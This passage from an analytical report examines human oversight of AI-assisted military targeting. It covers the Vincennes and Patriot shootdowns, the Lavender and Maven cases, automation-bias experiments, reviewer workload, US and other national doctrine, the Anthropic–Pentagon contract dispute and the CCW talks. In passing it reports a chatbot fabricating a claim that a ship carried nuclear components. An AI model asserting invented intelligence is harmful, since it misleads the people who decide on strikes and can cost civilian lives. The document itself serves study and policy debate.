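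Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US military's investigation, found that Aegis had worked as designed. Its recordings showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code. But one operator had reported a military code, probably because the equipment was still set to pick up signals from the airport the plane had left. Other crew members then told the captain that a fighter was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so the captain depended on what the crew called out. Fogarty concluded that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. The captain had less than four minutes to decide after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat, and the gun battle continued throughout. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*,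 notes that later investigations, including one by Newsweek, also blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

In 2003 the crew of a US Patriot battery, which fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles, acted on a computer error. On 23 March they shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both people on board. According to the British board of inquiry, the Patriot's computer had classified the jet as a missile diving at the battery's radar. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery had no link to a headquarters that could see the wider picture. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot.

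The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's record in 2005. It described the system's operation as largely automatic, which suited the heavy missile attacks its designers had expected. But the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties over Iraq, while Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles. With so many friendly flights, even a system that very rarely mistook an aircraft for a missile was likely to kill someone. The panel recommended giving the operators more involvement and control.

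The crew of the *Vincennes* overrode correct data, and the Patriot crew accepted a false classification. Both crews had only minutes to decide and no independent way to check what they believed. Requiring a human to make the final decision would not have prevented either shootdown, because a human was already in a position to make it.

### Israel's Lavender lists

Press accounts from Gaza describe much shorter checks on individual people. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that an AI system called Lavender rated how likely Palestinians were to belong to armed groups, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. By their account, officers early in the war often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm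 that the target was a man. One officer reported having "zero added-value as a human". A sample check had already found that about 10 per cent of the names were wrong.

The Israeli military denied this. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, so outsiders cannot easily test their account.

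If the officers are right, the check confirmed only that a target was male, so it could catch a woman listed by mistake but not a man. If the error rate held across all 37,000 names, about 3,700 were wrong, and most of those would have passed the check. Such a check may even reinforce the machine's error. JURIST cites a warning the State of Palestine gave at the UN talks in 2023 that a system may learn to associate all men of military age with fighting.

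### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher. The strike shows how people check targets that software helps to produce quickly. It was not an attack by an autonomous weapon system, because the missiles did not select the school themselves.

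The software was the Maven Smart System, built by the US company Palantir. It combines intelligence from many sources, recommends targets and lets staff plan strikes in a single program. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) puts the US total at more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said that with AI, work that used to take hours or days took seconds.

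The best-established cause of the strike is outdated data. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026) reports that a preliminary US investigation found Central Command officers had created the coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite pictures from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

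AI's role is less certain because public information about it comes mainly from unnamed officials. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises what people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some personnel relied too heavily on the system. They expected it to flag outdated or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. The pace of the opening attack also left less time for extra confirmation. Nobody from the teams that work to reduce civilian harm examined the site before the missiles were launched. Those teams had shrunk by about 90 per cent across the department, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one.

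Palantir told Bloomberg that there is no evidence its software was at fault, and that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies". After the strike, it added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said these had already caught some anomalies. The new features suggest that software could have performed the check some users wrongly assumed it was performing, though they do not prove that the old version malfunctioned.

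Accounts also differ on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, did when it was used in Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times (2026) wrote that it helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. No published evidence shows that Claude picked the school.

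The Pentagon had not published any of its findings by 26 November, when O'Connor wrote. Investigators submitted them to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, and an official said the later delay was because the failures went back years. Members of Congress demanded the findings' release in July, and one asked in October for a publication date. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this "went beyond mere negligence".

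Human error and trust in AI could both have contributed to the strike, though Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* treats them as competing explanations. People let the record go out of date long before Maven processed it, and trust in Maven may then have removed the last point at which someone would have questioned it. Semafor also points out that reviewers with only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt it. More time with the same file would therefore not have saved the school. A search outside the file might have, since the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

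### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers can measure it well in experiments, where they know the right answer and decide when the machine will give a false one. Accident inquiries are a poor measure of it because they start from cases that went wrong.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. They made a first choice, saw advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that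 a short introductory course might make military operators more prone to automation bias, although the participants were members of the public with no lives at stake.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 558 participants in total. Participants briefly saw a series of images, judged whether each showed enemies or civilians, and decided whether to fire a drone's missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their judgement in 58 per cent of cases in one experiment and 67 per cent in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than chance. However, the images appeared too briefly for anyone to be sure, so participants had some reason to listen to a second opinion.

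The design of the task also affects how well people supervise. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a randomised experiment by Beck and colleagues, 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggested labels for images. Some only had to flag errors, while others also had to correct them. The extra work made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions. If rejecting a target means filling in a form and approving it takes one click, reviewers will probably approve more bad targets. The experiment also found that participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

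Expertise does not remove the bias either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave six medical cases, with advice from a language model, to 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Half received correct advice in every case, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three. The first group scored about 85 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the second about 73 per cent. The trial was small, and diagnosing patients differs from reviewing military targets.

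In these experiments, people who could reject a machine's advice often failed to do so, even when their own first answer was right. That finding applies to a command post, though the percentages do not. None of the experiments measured how often soldiers wrongly approve real targets.

### What wears judgement down

Lack of time is the most obvious reason human supervision can fail. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have exceedingly little time to review targets and that mistakes will follow. In a few seconds, a reviewer can check that a file is complete and the coordinates match, but cannot find out whether the information in it is true.

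Dividing attention among several weapons has a similar effect. If each drone needs a check at least every *T* minutes and a check takes *c* minutes, one operator can supervise at most *T* ÷ *c* drones. An operator who needs one minute per check could cover 31 sites at the 31-minute interval from the launcher example, but only three at the three-minute interval for busier sites. If a problem at one of those three sites takes ten minutes to resolve, the operator misses every check at the other two during that time. A manufacturer's claim that one person can control 50 drones therefore means little unless one knows where the drones will fly.

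People also judge badly when they cannot see how the machine reached its answer. A recommendation that identifies a site as a military facility looks equally reliable whether it is based on yesterday's photograph or a ten-year-old record. Language models add to the problem because they write fluently, which makes a false statement look much like a true one. Torpey mentions a US special operations analyst whose chatbot invented a claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. A reviewer who cannot trace a claim to a source can only accept it or start the work again.

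Operators can also miss errors when they have plenty of time but little to do. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer moving around a dial and report its occasional double jumps. Their performance dropped noticeably within half an hour. People also miss more errors when errors are rare. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe et al., 2005) reports that volunteers looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7 per cent of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Operators may therefore supervise a more reliable weapon less reliably, because they have seen it be right so often that they no longer expect an error.

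### One reviewer and a thousand targets

In Iran, 1,000 targets in 24 hours meant one every 86 seconds. The average over the 38 days was about 342 a day, or one roughly every four minutes. The table shows how many people would be needed to check 1,000 targets in a day if each worked a 12-hour shift without a break.

| Time spent on each target | Targets one reviewer can check in a shift | Reviewers needed |
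|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 2,160 | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 360 | 3 |
| 10 minutes | 72 | 14 |
| 30 minutes | 24 | 42 |
| 2 hours | 6 | 167 |

The one person left on Central Command's civilian-harm team could have spent 43 seconds on each target, compared with about seven minutes for the original team of ten.

A reviewer who only just keeps up will also build a queue, because targets do not arrive evenly. In the standard model, where arrivals and review times both vary at random, the average wait before a review begins is

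*s* × *ρ* ÷ (1 − *ρ*),

where *s* is the average review time and *ρ* is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. With one target every 86 seconds, a reviewer who takes 60 seconds on average keeps each target waiting for about two minutes. One who takes 80 seconds keeps it waiting for about 17 minutes, and one who takes 90 seconds never catches up. Officers waiting to strike a moving launcher will press the reviewer to go faster, and taking a quarter less time over each file makes the delay almost disappear.

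For the first day of a planned war, though, the shortage of time is partly a choice, because militaries prepare target lists long in advance. Two reviewers could spend half an hour on each of 1,000 targets in three weeks. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for several years. Hundreds of new locations were reportedly added in the final weeks, which increased the work but did not make careful review impossible. Time pressure is harder to avoid later, when targets move and new ones appear every few minutes.

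Suppose that 2 per cent of the 1,000 targets, or 20, are wrong. A reviewer who misses 30 per cent of errors lets six through. A second reviewer with the same miss rate would reduce that to about two (0.3 × 0.3 × 20 = 1.8), but only if the two make their mistakes independently. If the errors come from an outdated database that both consult, they will approve the same schools as targets. Adding a second reviewer is therefore much less useful than adding a second source of information.

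### Approval and judgement

A reviewer approves a strike by pressing a button or signing a form, but judging it requires information that could show the target to be wrong, enough time and knowledge to use that information, and the authority to say no. A practical test is whether the reviewer would have decided differently if the target had been a civilian. On the officers' account, a strike on a man wrongly placed on the Lavender list would still have been approved.

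Some of the demands in Eklund's survey are for "sufficient time" either to intervene or to deliberate, which blurs the difference between the two. An operator can intervene in two seconds if the abort button works that quickly, but deliberating takes however long the operator needs to find out whether there is a reason to press the button.

Like the F-16 pilot in the earlier example, the person who gives final approval may rely on judgements made by others. Ekelhof describes NATO's six-phase targeting process, in which staff analyse, vet and validate possible targets before anyone assigns a weapon to them. If they did that work well and recently, the final approval can reasonably be brief. A brief approval becomes dangerous when everyone assumes that somebody else checked the target. In the Minab case, according to the account given to Bloomberg, some of the staff thought the software had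 done the checking.

The number of approvals is therefore a poor measure of human control. A commander who spends a morning studying one road, sets narrow limits and then launches drones without watching them may have exercised more judgement than an officer who approves 500 targets in a night, even though only the officer is in the loop. A military could measure what its reviewers contribute by adding targets it knows to be false to their queue and counting how many they reject, much as airports test screeners by projecting images of weapons onto baggage scans.

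### Whether machines would do better

If people supervise this badly, removing them might save lives. The *Vincennes* case supports the idea, since the frightened crew got it wrong even though the computer had the right data. So does the record of ordinary air strikes. The New York Times, drawing on a hidden Pentagon archive, described how American forces killed a family in Mosul because they mistook the family's car for a bomb. In Ramadi, observers saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object". It was a child, who died in the strike. Machines already do some protective tasks better than people. The Washington Institute notes that an American general credits AI with cutting the time to get threat warnings to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

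These cases show that people make terrible mistakes, but they do not show that a machine would make fewer. The Patriot's computer misclassified the Tornado, so an automatic battery would also have fired. At Minab the error was in the data, so software that attacked every recommended site would also have hit the school. The bad supervision in these cases does not prove that supervision is useless. A fair test would compare the machine with a reviewer who has enough time and a separate source of information, rather than a rushed reviewer with a single database.

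To support the claim, someone would have to compare at least three arrangements: people working alone, the machine working alone, and the machine with a properly equipped supervisor. Each would need the same kinds of target, similar places and the same sensors. If commanders used the machine over empty sea and kept human crews for crowded towns, the machine would look safer however well it worked. Investigators would then have to establish who died in each strike without relying on the machine's own log. They would also have to count the lawful targets each arrangement missed, since a weapon can avoid harming civilians by never firing.

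Total harm matters as well as the error rate. Lawfare points out that AI can increase the number of targets an operator engages. If human crews carry out 100 strikes and 4 per cent hit civilians by mistake, that is four mistaken strikes. A machine with half that error rate would make six if it carried out 300 strikes. The extra strikes might still shorten the war and save lives overall, but that would need separate evidence.

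The comparison would also need about 2,300 strikes in each group to distinguish an error rate of 2 per cent from one of 1 per cent with the usual statistical confidence. In February 2024, after attacks on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, a US official credited Maven's algorithms with helping to identify them. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, calls this the first time the US military had publicly said so about individual strikes. Eighty-five targets are far too few for this comparison. The 13,000 targets in Iran would be enough if someone investigated the outcomes and recorded how much AI and human review had gone into each strike. But the results would soon be out of date. Palantir's chief technology officer said in October 2026 that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI (Stan 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*), so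 figures from the spring would describe a system that the military no longer uses in the same form.

Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether a human or a machine decides matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Until militaries make these checks and publish the results, the claim that machines would do better than humans is most credible for narrow tasks that testers can repeat thousands of times, such as shooting down missiles over open sea. It is least credible for choosing targets in towns, where nobody has published a comparison of humans and machines and where a mistake is most likely to kill civilians.

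## Human judgement in national doctrine

A government can limit how its own forces use autonomous weapons without waiting for a treaty or for agreement about what IHL already requires. The defence ministry can issue an order that binds everyone in the chain of command. The order may be stricter than the law, for instance by requiring someone to watch every strike, or it may add very little. How far a national policy goes depends on whether it requires a human to approve each attack, to watch it, or to be able to stop it, and on who may waive the rules.

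### The American directive and its pending revision

The United States has published the most detailed policy. Its defence department issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the 2023 version as the latest in March 2026.

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days to update it, until 3 September, and required annual reviews after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

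The memorandum gives conflicting guidance on what the new version should require. It tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid use of AI, but it also requires the AI they adopt to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor what a system does and correct it when necessary. A drone without an antenna would not meet that requirement. However, the memorandum requires only that people have this ability, not that they use it during an attack.

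Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and Marine veteran, asked Hegseth whether 90 days left enough time to study the dangers. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Gallego warned that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after an accident involving friendly troops or local civilians. An enemy might therefore try to cause such an accident by tricking a hastily fielded weapon. This gives a military a reason to keep strict rules even if it cares only about its own operations.

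Meanwhile, the department is preparing to use many more of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a four-star headquarters that would unite the military's scattered drone programmes and begin operating by 1 October 2027.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The central clause of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires engineers to design weapons that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. A separate clause requires the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

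Neither clause requires a human to approve each engagement. The United States said in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks that "appropriate" is a flexible term, because the right level of judgement differs between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. The directive also treats operator-supervised weapons as only one kind of autonomous weapon, so it allows for others that nobody supervises. The commander on the road could comply by studying the traffic, choosing suitable drones, setting narrow limits and then closing the screen.

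Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 policy, compares it with the new text clause by clause in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). He notes that the department kept the phrase about human judgment but softened the testing requirement. Tests once had to "ensure" that a weapon worked as intended, and now they must "provide sufficient confidence" that it does. The new text also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels, without defining "acceptable".

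Some vagueness is reasonable in a rule that covers so many kinds of weapon, but it leaves the department to decide, usually in private, how much judgement is enough. There would be no fixed standard for judging a commander accused of exercising too little.

### Time, area and lost links

The 2012 directive limited how long an engagement could last, and the 2023 version added a limit on where it could take place. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intend. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field a weapon without these limits. Yet the directive gives no figures for either one, so a commander who intends a three-day hunt across a district satisfies this clause just as well as one who intends twenty minutes over a single road.

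A weapon that cannot stay within its limits must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator before continuing. A drone without a radio link can only end the engagement. If a headwind delays the commander's drones until their two hours are up, they must break off. The clause does not protect a bus that the drones mistake for a truck within the permitted time and area, because the drones have not exceeded any limit.

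The directive no longer has a separate rule on lost links. The 2012 version required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms not start choosing their own targets when communications failed. The current version instead lists "communications degradation" and jamming among the causes of failure, and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failure. It still covers some lost-link cases indirectly. A drone that is meant to select new targets once its link fails has an autonomous mode, and a weapon with such a mode generally needs approval from senior officials. With that approval, the drone may select new targets after losing its link.

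Operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating a weapon's functions, and the controls must show the weapon's status. The directive also incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. That principle comes closest to a general duty to be able to stop a weapon, but it is unclear whether the weapon's own shutdown mechanism would satisfy it.

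### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff belong to both groups. Before development, the officials must verify that the design allows appropriate human judgement, keeps the weapon within its limits of time and area, and accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. Before fielding, they must verify that realistic tests and a legal review have taken place, that training is adequate, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review.

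Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review if they have no intended autonomous mode. They may engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Under the 2023 version, a particular formation of tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not. Drones are therefore semi-autonomous if the commander spots four trucks and sends the drones to destroy them, but autonomous if the commander tells them to find trucks of that type along the road. American policy thus distinguishes selecting a category from selecting a target, although the US government has argued that the law permits both.

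The word "intended" matters here because, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, some weapons could already run by themselves and only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. The directive forbids commanders to use or modify a weapon beyond its exemption without specific approval, but the weapon may have no technical barrier to stop them.

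Supervised defensive weapons are also exempt if they engage "materiel", the American term for equipment. The 2012 version required people to be near such a weapon, where they could switch it off by hand. The current version lets an operator elsewhere connect to the weapon over a network. It also allows a supervised weapon to defend an uncrewed ship or vehicle, even against attacks slow and small enough for people to handle. Supervision in these cases may depend entirely on the network connection. The restriction to materiel still leaves people at risk because equipment can be crewed. The British Tornado that the Patriot battery shot down in 2003 had two people inside.

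The directive doesn't apply to mines, cyber weapons or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion covers much of the software that finds targets for people to approve. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software should itself count as an autonomous weapon if it selects targets and directs drones to attack them without further human intervention. This would close an important gap, but the definition would still exclude programs that only recommend targets, as Maven did before the Minab strike. CSIS also suggests covering any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would include those programs and many others.

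The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Scharre calls this an escape clause. In the 2012 version, the officials who conduct the review had to request the waiver together, but now any one of them can request it. A weapon fielded under a waiver must still meet the general standard of human judgment, but senior officials need not have verified that it does. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver.

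### How other states answer the same questions

The United Kingdom's 2022 policy on defence AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, opposes systems that operate without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their life. Under the policy, this involvement could be real-time supervision or simply setting a weapon's operating limits beforehand. The British government also says that it has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop them. In 2023 a House of Lords committee asked it to define autonomous weapons, but it declined, which makes the promise difficult to test.

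Britain turned its principles into internal rules in November 2024 with JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer to oversee responsible AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks and refer serious ones upward. Like the American review, the directive makes particular people answerable internally, but it does not set one level of supervision for every weapon.

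France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons, which would act outside any chain of command, setting their own objectives or changing their mission without human approval. It allows partially autonomous weapons, which may select and engage targets within a mission that humans have defined, provided that commanders remain responsible and keep sufficient control. If the Ukrainian reconstruction is right, the Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia would probably not count as fully autonomous under this definition, because it did not change its mission. The French ban therefore covers weapons that few armies would want and leaves most of the difficult cases in the permitted category.

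China's definition is narrower still. Its papers for the Geneva talks describe an unacceptable autonomous weapon as lethal, free of human control throughout its task, impossible to terminate, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If the ban covers only weapons with all of these features, a manufacturer could avoid it by adding an off switch. A 2022 Chinese paper partly addresses this by stating that acceptable weapons must always remain under human control and that humans must be able to suspend them at any time. Read literally, this is a stricter rule on stopping than the American one, but it is a proposal for international regulation and does not indicate what Chinese officers must do in the field.

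Russia agrees that humans should control autonomous weapons but wants each state to choose how. In its papers, it mentions limits on targets, time and area as well as human intervention, and says direct control is only one option. In 2019 it proposed a definition of these weapons that excluded "ordnance", so a drone that explodes on its target might not count as an autonomous weapon.

Australia described its approach in 2019 as a "system of control", with safeguards at every stage from design and testing to training, targeting orders and review after an operation. None of these safeguards has to be a person watching the strike. The approach is a sensible way to find gaps before a weapon goes into use, but it can spread responsibility so widely that the people at each stage rely on those at another to catch errors.

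| State | Must a human approve each attack? | Must someone watch? | Must someone be able to stop it? | Who may waive or change this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Only for some exempt weapons | Expected of AI, but no live link required | Deputy secretary can waive the review; secretary can revise the directive |
| United Kingdom | No | Depends on context | Depends on context | Ministers |
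| France | No, but a human must approve changes to the mission | Depends on the weapon | Commanders must keep sufficient control | The government |
| China | No | Not stated | Yes, for "acceptable" weapons | Not stated |
| Russia | No | No | One option among several | The state itself |
| Australia | No | Depends on context | Depends on context | The government |

None of the six requires a human to approve every attack. They differ more over stopping a weapon. China has the firmest wording on that point but gives outsiders the fewest ways to check whether its forces comply.

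In 2023 the United States tried to spread its approach through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. Endorsing states agree to train personnel, test systems, keep military AI within a responsible human chain of command, and be able to respond to unintended behaviour, for example by deactivating a system. The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors, but it may give a small defence ministry without its own policy a list of measures to start from.

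### Turning policy into rules of engagement

An instruction to exercise "appropriate" judgement gives a drone operator little guidance on its own. The detail comes from rules of engagement, which are orders specifying when, where and against whom forces may use force, and who must authorise it. These rules may be stricter than the law for political or military reasons, but they cannot permit anything the law forbids.

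For the drones on the road, a headquarters might turn the American policy into orders like these:

| What the policy leaves open | What an order could specify |
|---|---|
| The appropriate level of judgement | The battalion commander authorises the launch after seeing pictures of the road less than 30 minutes old |
| The time frame | The drones stop attacking at 07:45, before the market opens |
| The area | Eight kilometres of road, excluding the stretch beside the hospital |
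| The targets | Moving trucks of one military type, with no more than five strikes |
| What happens if the link fails | The drones break off and return |
| Who can stop the attack | The operator watching the feed can recall the drones without asking permission |
| Who can change the order | Only brigade headquarters can extend the time or area |

The order gives the operator a duty to watch and the authority to act. Without that authority, the operator would have to ask a colonel first, and permission might come only after the bus had burned. US military law also punishes disobedience of a lawful order, and it is much easier to prove at a court-martial that an operator left the screen than that a commander's judgement was not "appropriate".

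Rules of engagement can also loosen control very quickly. A headquarters that required its crews to approve every target in the morning could let the drones choose their own targets by the afternoon, without changing the equipment. Under the American directive, the drones would need prior approval for that mode, but commanders would then decide whether to use it. Militaries usually keep these rules secret, with some justification, since an enemy who knew that the drones attacked only moving trucks would park its trucks to avoid attack.

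Some armies have not yet written the more detailed instructions that units need. An article on The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, compares allied policies on AI targeting and offers five draft procedures for units because the army's formal doctrine did not yet include them.

### Secrecy, repeal and the people harmed

Governments can adapt national policy to new weapons much faster than they can negotiate a treaty. Hegseth had 90 days to revise a directive that applies to the whole department, while a treaty may take years. A ministry's policy can also include technical details that more than a hundred states would never agree on, and the ministry can discipline people who ignore them.

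Outsiders can rarely tell how the Pentagon applies its directive on autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop (2023) found that officials would not discuss which weapons had gone through the directive's senior review or would need to. In 2026 the department was still largely unwilling to discuss the subject. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that, as of 2019, seven years after the policy began, no weapon had been required to undergo the review. The military may have been cautious about autonomous weapons, or it may have defined its weapons so that they didn't need approval. The directive also does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones. Congress learns more than the public because laws it passed in 2023 and 2024 require the department to report changes to the directive and to report periodically on approvals and deployments.

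A government can also repeal its policy as easily as it adopted it. In a single sentence, the 2026 memorandum rescinded an earlier presidential memorandum on AI and its guidance, which had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove the human from the loop in decisions on nuclear weapons. Congress's statement of policy on nuclear decisions remains, because a president cannot repeal a statute by memorandum.

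National policy offers even less to the people a strike harms. The memorandum expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the United States, and the directive instructs officials without giving victims a legal claim. The parents of a child killed by an unreviewed drone could cite the missing review as evidence of carelessness, but they would need another legal basis for a claim.

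A statute could correct some of these weaknesses. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026. The bill would write the review process into law and require the department to keep a register of failures and near misses. It would also require records of how weapons select targets, and require weapons to allow human supervision and intervention. The supervision requirement goes beyond the directive, which doesn't apply one to every weapon. But the office that would check the test results faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The House version deferred more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered the bill's path through Congress uncertain. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill would also repeat the phrase "appropriate levels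 of human judgment" without explaining what that judgement involves.

### A supplier tries to impose the duty

In 2026 Anthropic, a private company, tried to use a contract to set a stricter limit than the directive's. It had supplied Claude to the Pentagon on terms that excluded fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January Hegseth ordered the department to require its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to give up the two restrictions.

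The company argued that current models were too unreliable to run autonomous weapons without human oversight, though it did not object to such weapons in principle. The department replied that the law and the military chain of command should determine how the armed forces use a tool, not the company that sells it. The department wanted freedom to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and neither American law nor the directive prohibits fully autonomous weapons.

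Both sides had a reasonable concern. A manufacturer knows its product's weaknesses, and nobody thinks it improper for an aircraft maker to state the speed at which the wings may fail. But a commander can't plan an operation around software that a company might withdraw halfway through. Buyers and sellers usually prevent this by agreeing on the limits before they sign a contract. The department was trying to change terms it had already accepted, although it was free to buy from someone else.

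In February and March the government ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other defence contractors. Liang calls the department's actions against an American technology firm unprecedented. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate statute while it considered the case.

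The June memorandum turned the department's position into general policy. It orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, and limits any exception to a year. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, thinks this is aimed at companies that want to restrict how the government uses their products. Nguyen and Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, note that many see it as a response to the Anthropic dispute. The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. A supplier would then have no technical way to enforce its restrictions and would have to rely on a court.

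According to Palantir's chief technology officer, the Pentagon had replaced Anthropic's AI by October. Anthropic had kept to its restriction but could not impose it on anyone else. OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the department in February. The wording it published bars its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". That restriction may cover very little, because Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment and does not use the term "human control". The department can also change its policy, on which the restriction partly depends.

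A contract also has practical limits as a way to protect civilians. The supplier may never learn how the military uses its model in a secret operation, and the people under the drones are not parties to the agreement. A contractual restriction would change what the armed forces do only if competing suppliers insisted on it too, and under the memorandum each that did would risk losing its government contracts.

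## Writing the duty into a treaty

Unlike a single ministry's directive or a supplier's contract, a treaty can bind the army of every government that accepts it. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. In 2016, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts, they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on the subject. The group works by consensus, so one government can block a text that all the others support.

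Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes the group's 2023 mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Diplomats could therefore draft rules on human control without first agreeing whether those rules would become law. This kept opponents of a treaty in the talks, but it also left governments arguing over "must" and "should" without knowing whether the rules would be binding.

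### The December 2025 draft

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" as the talks went on. The 18 December version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), provides that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. States "should" achieve this through several measures.

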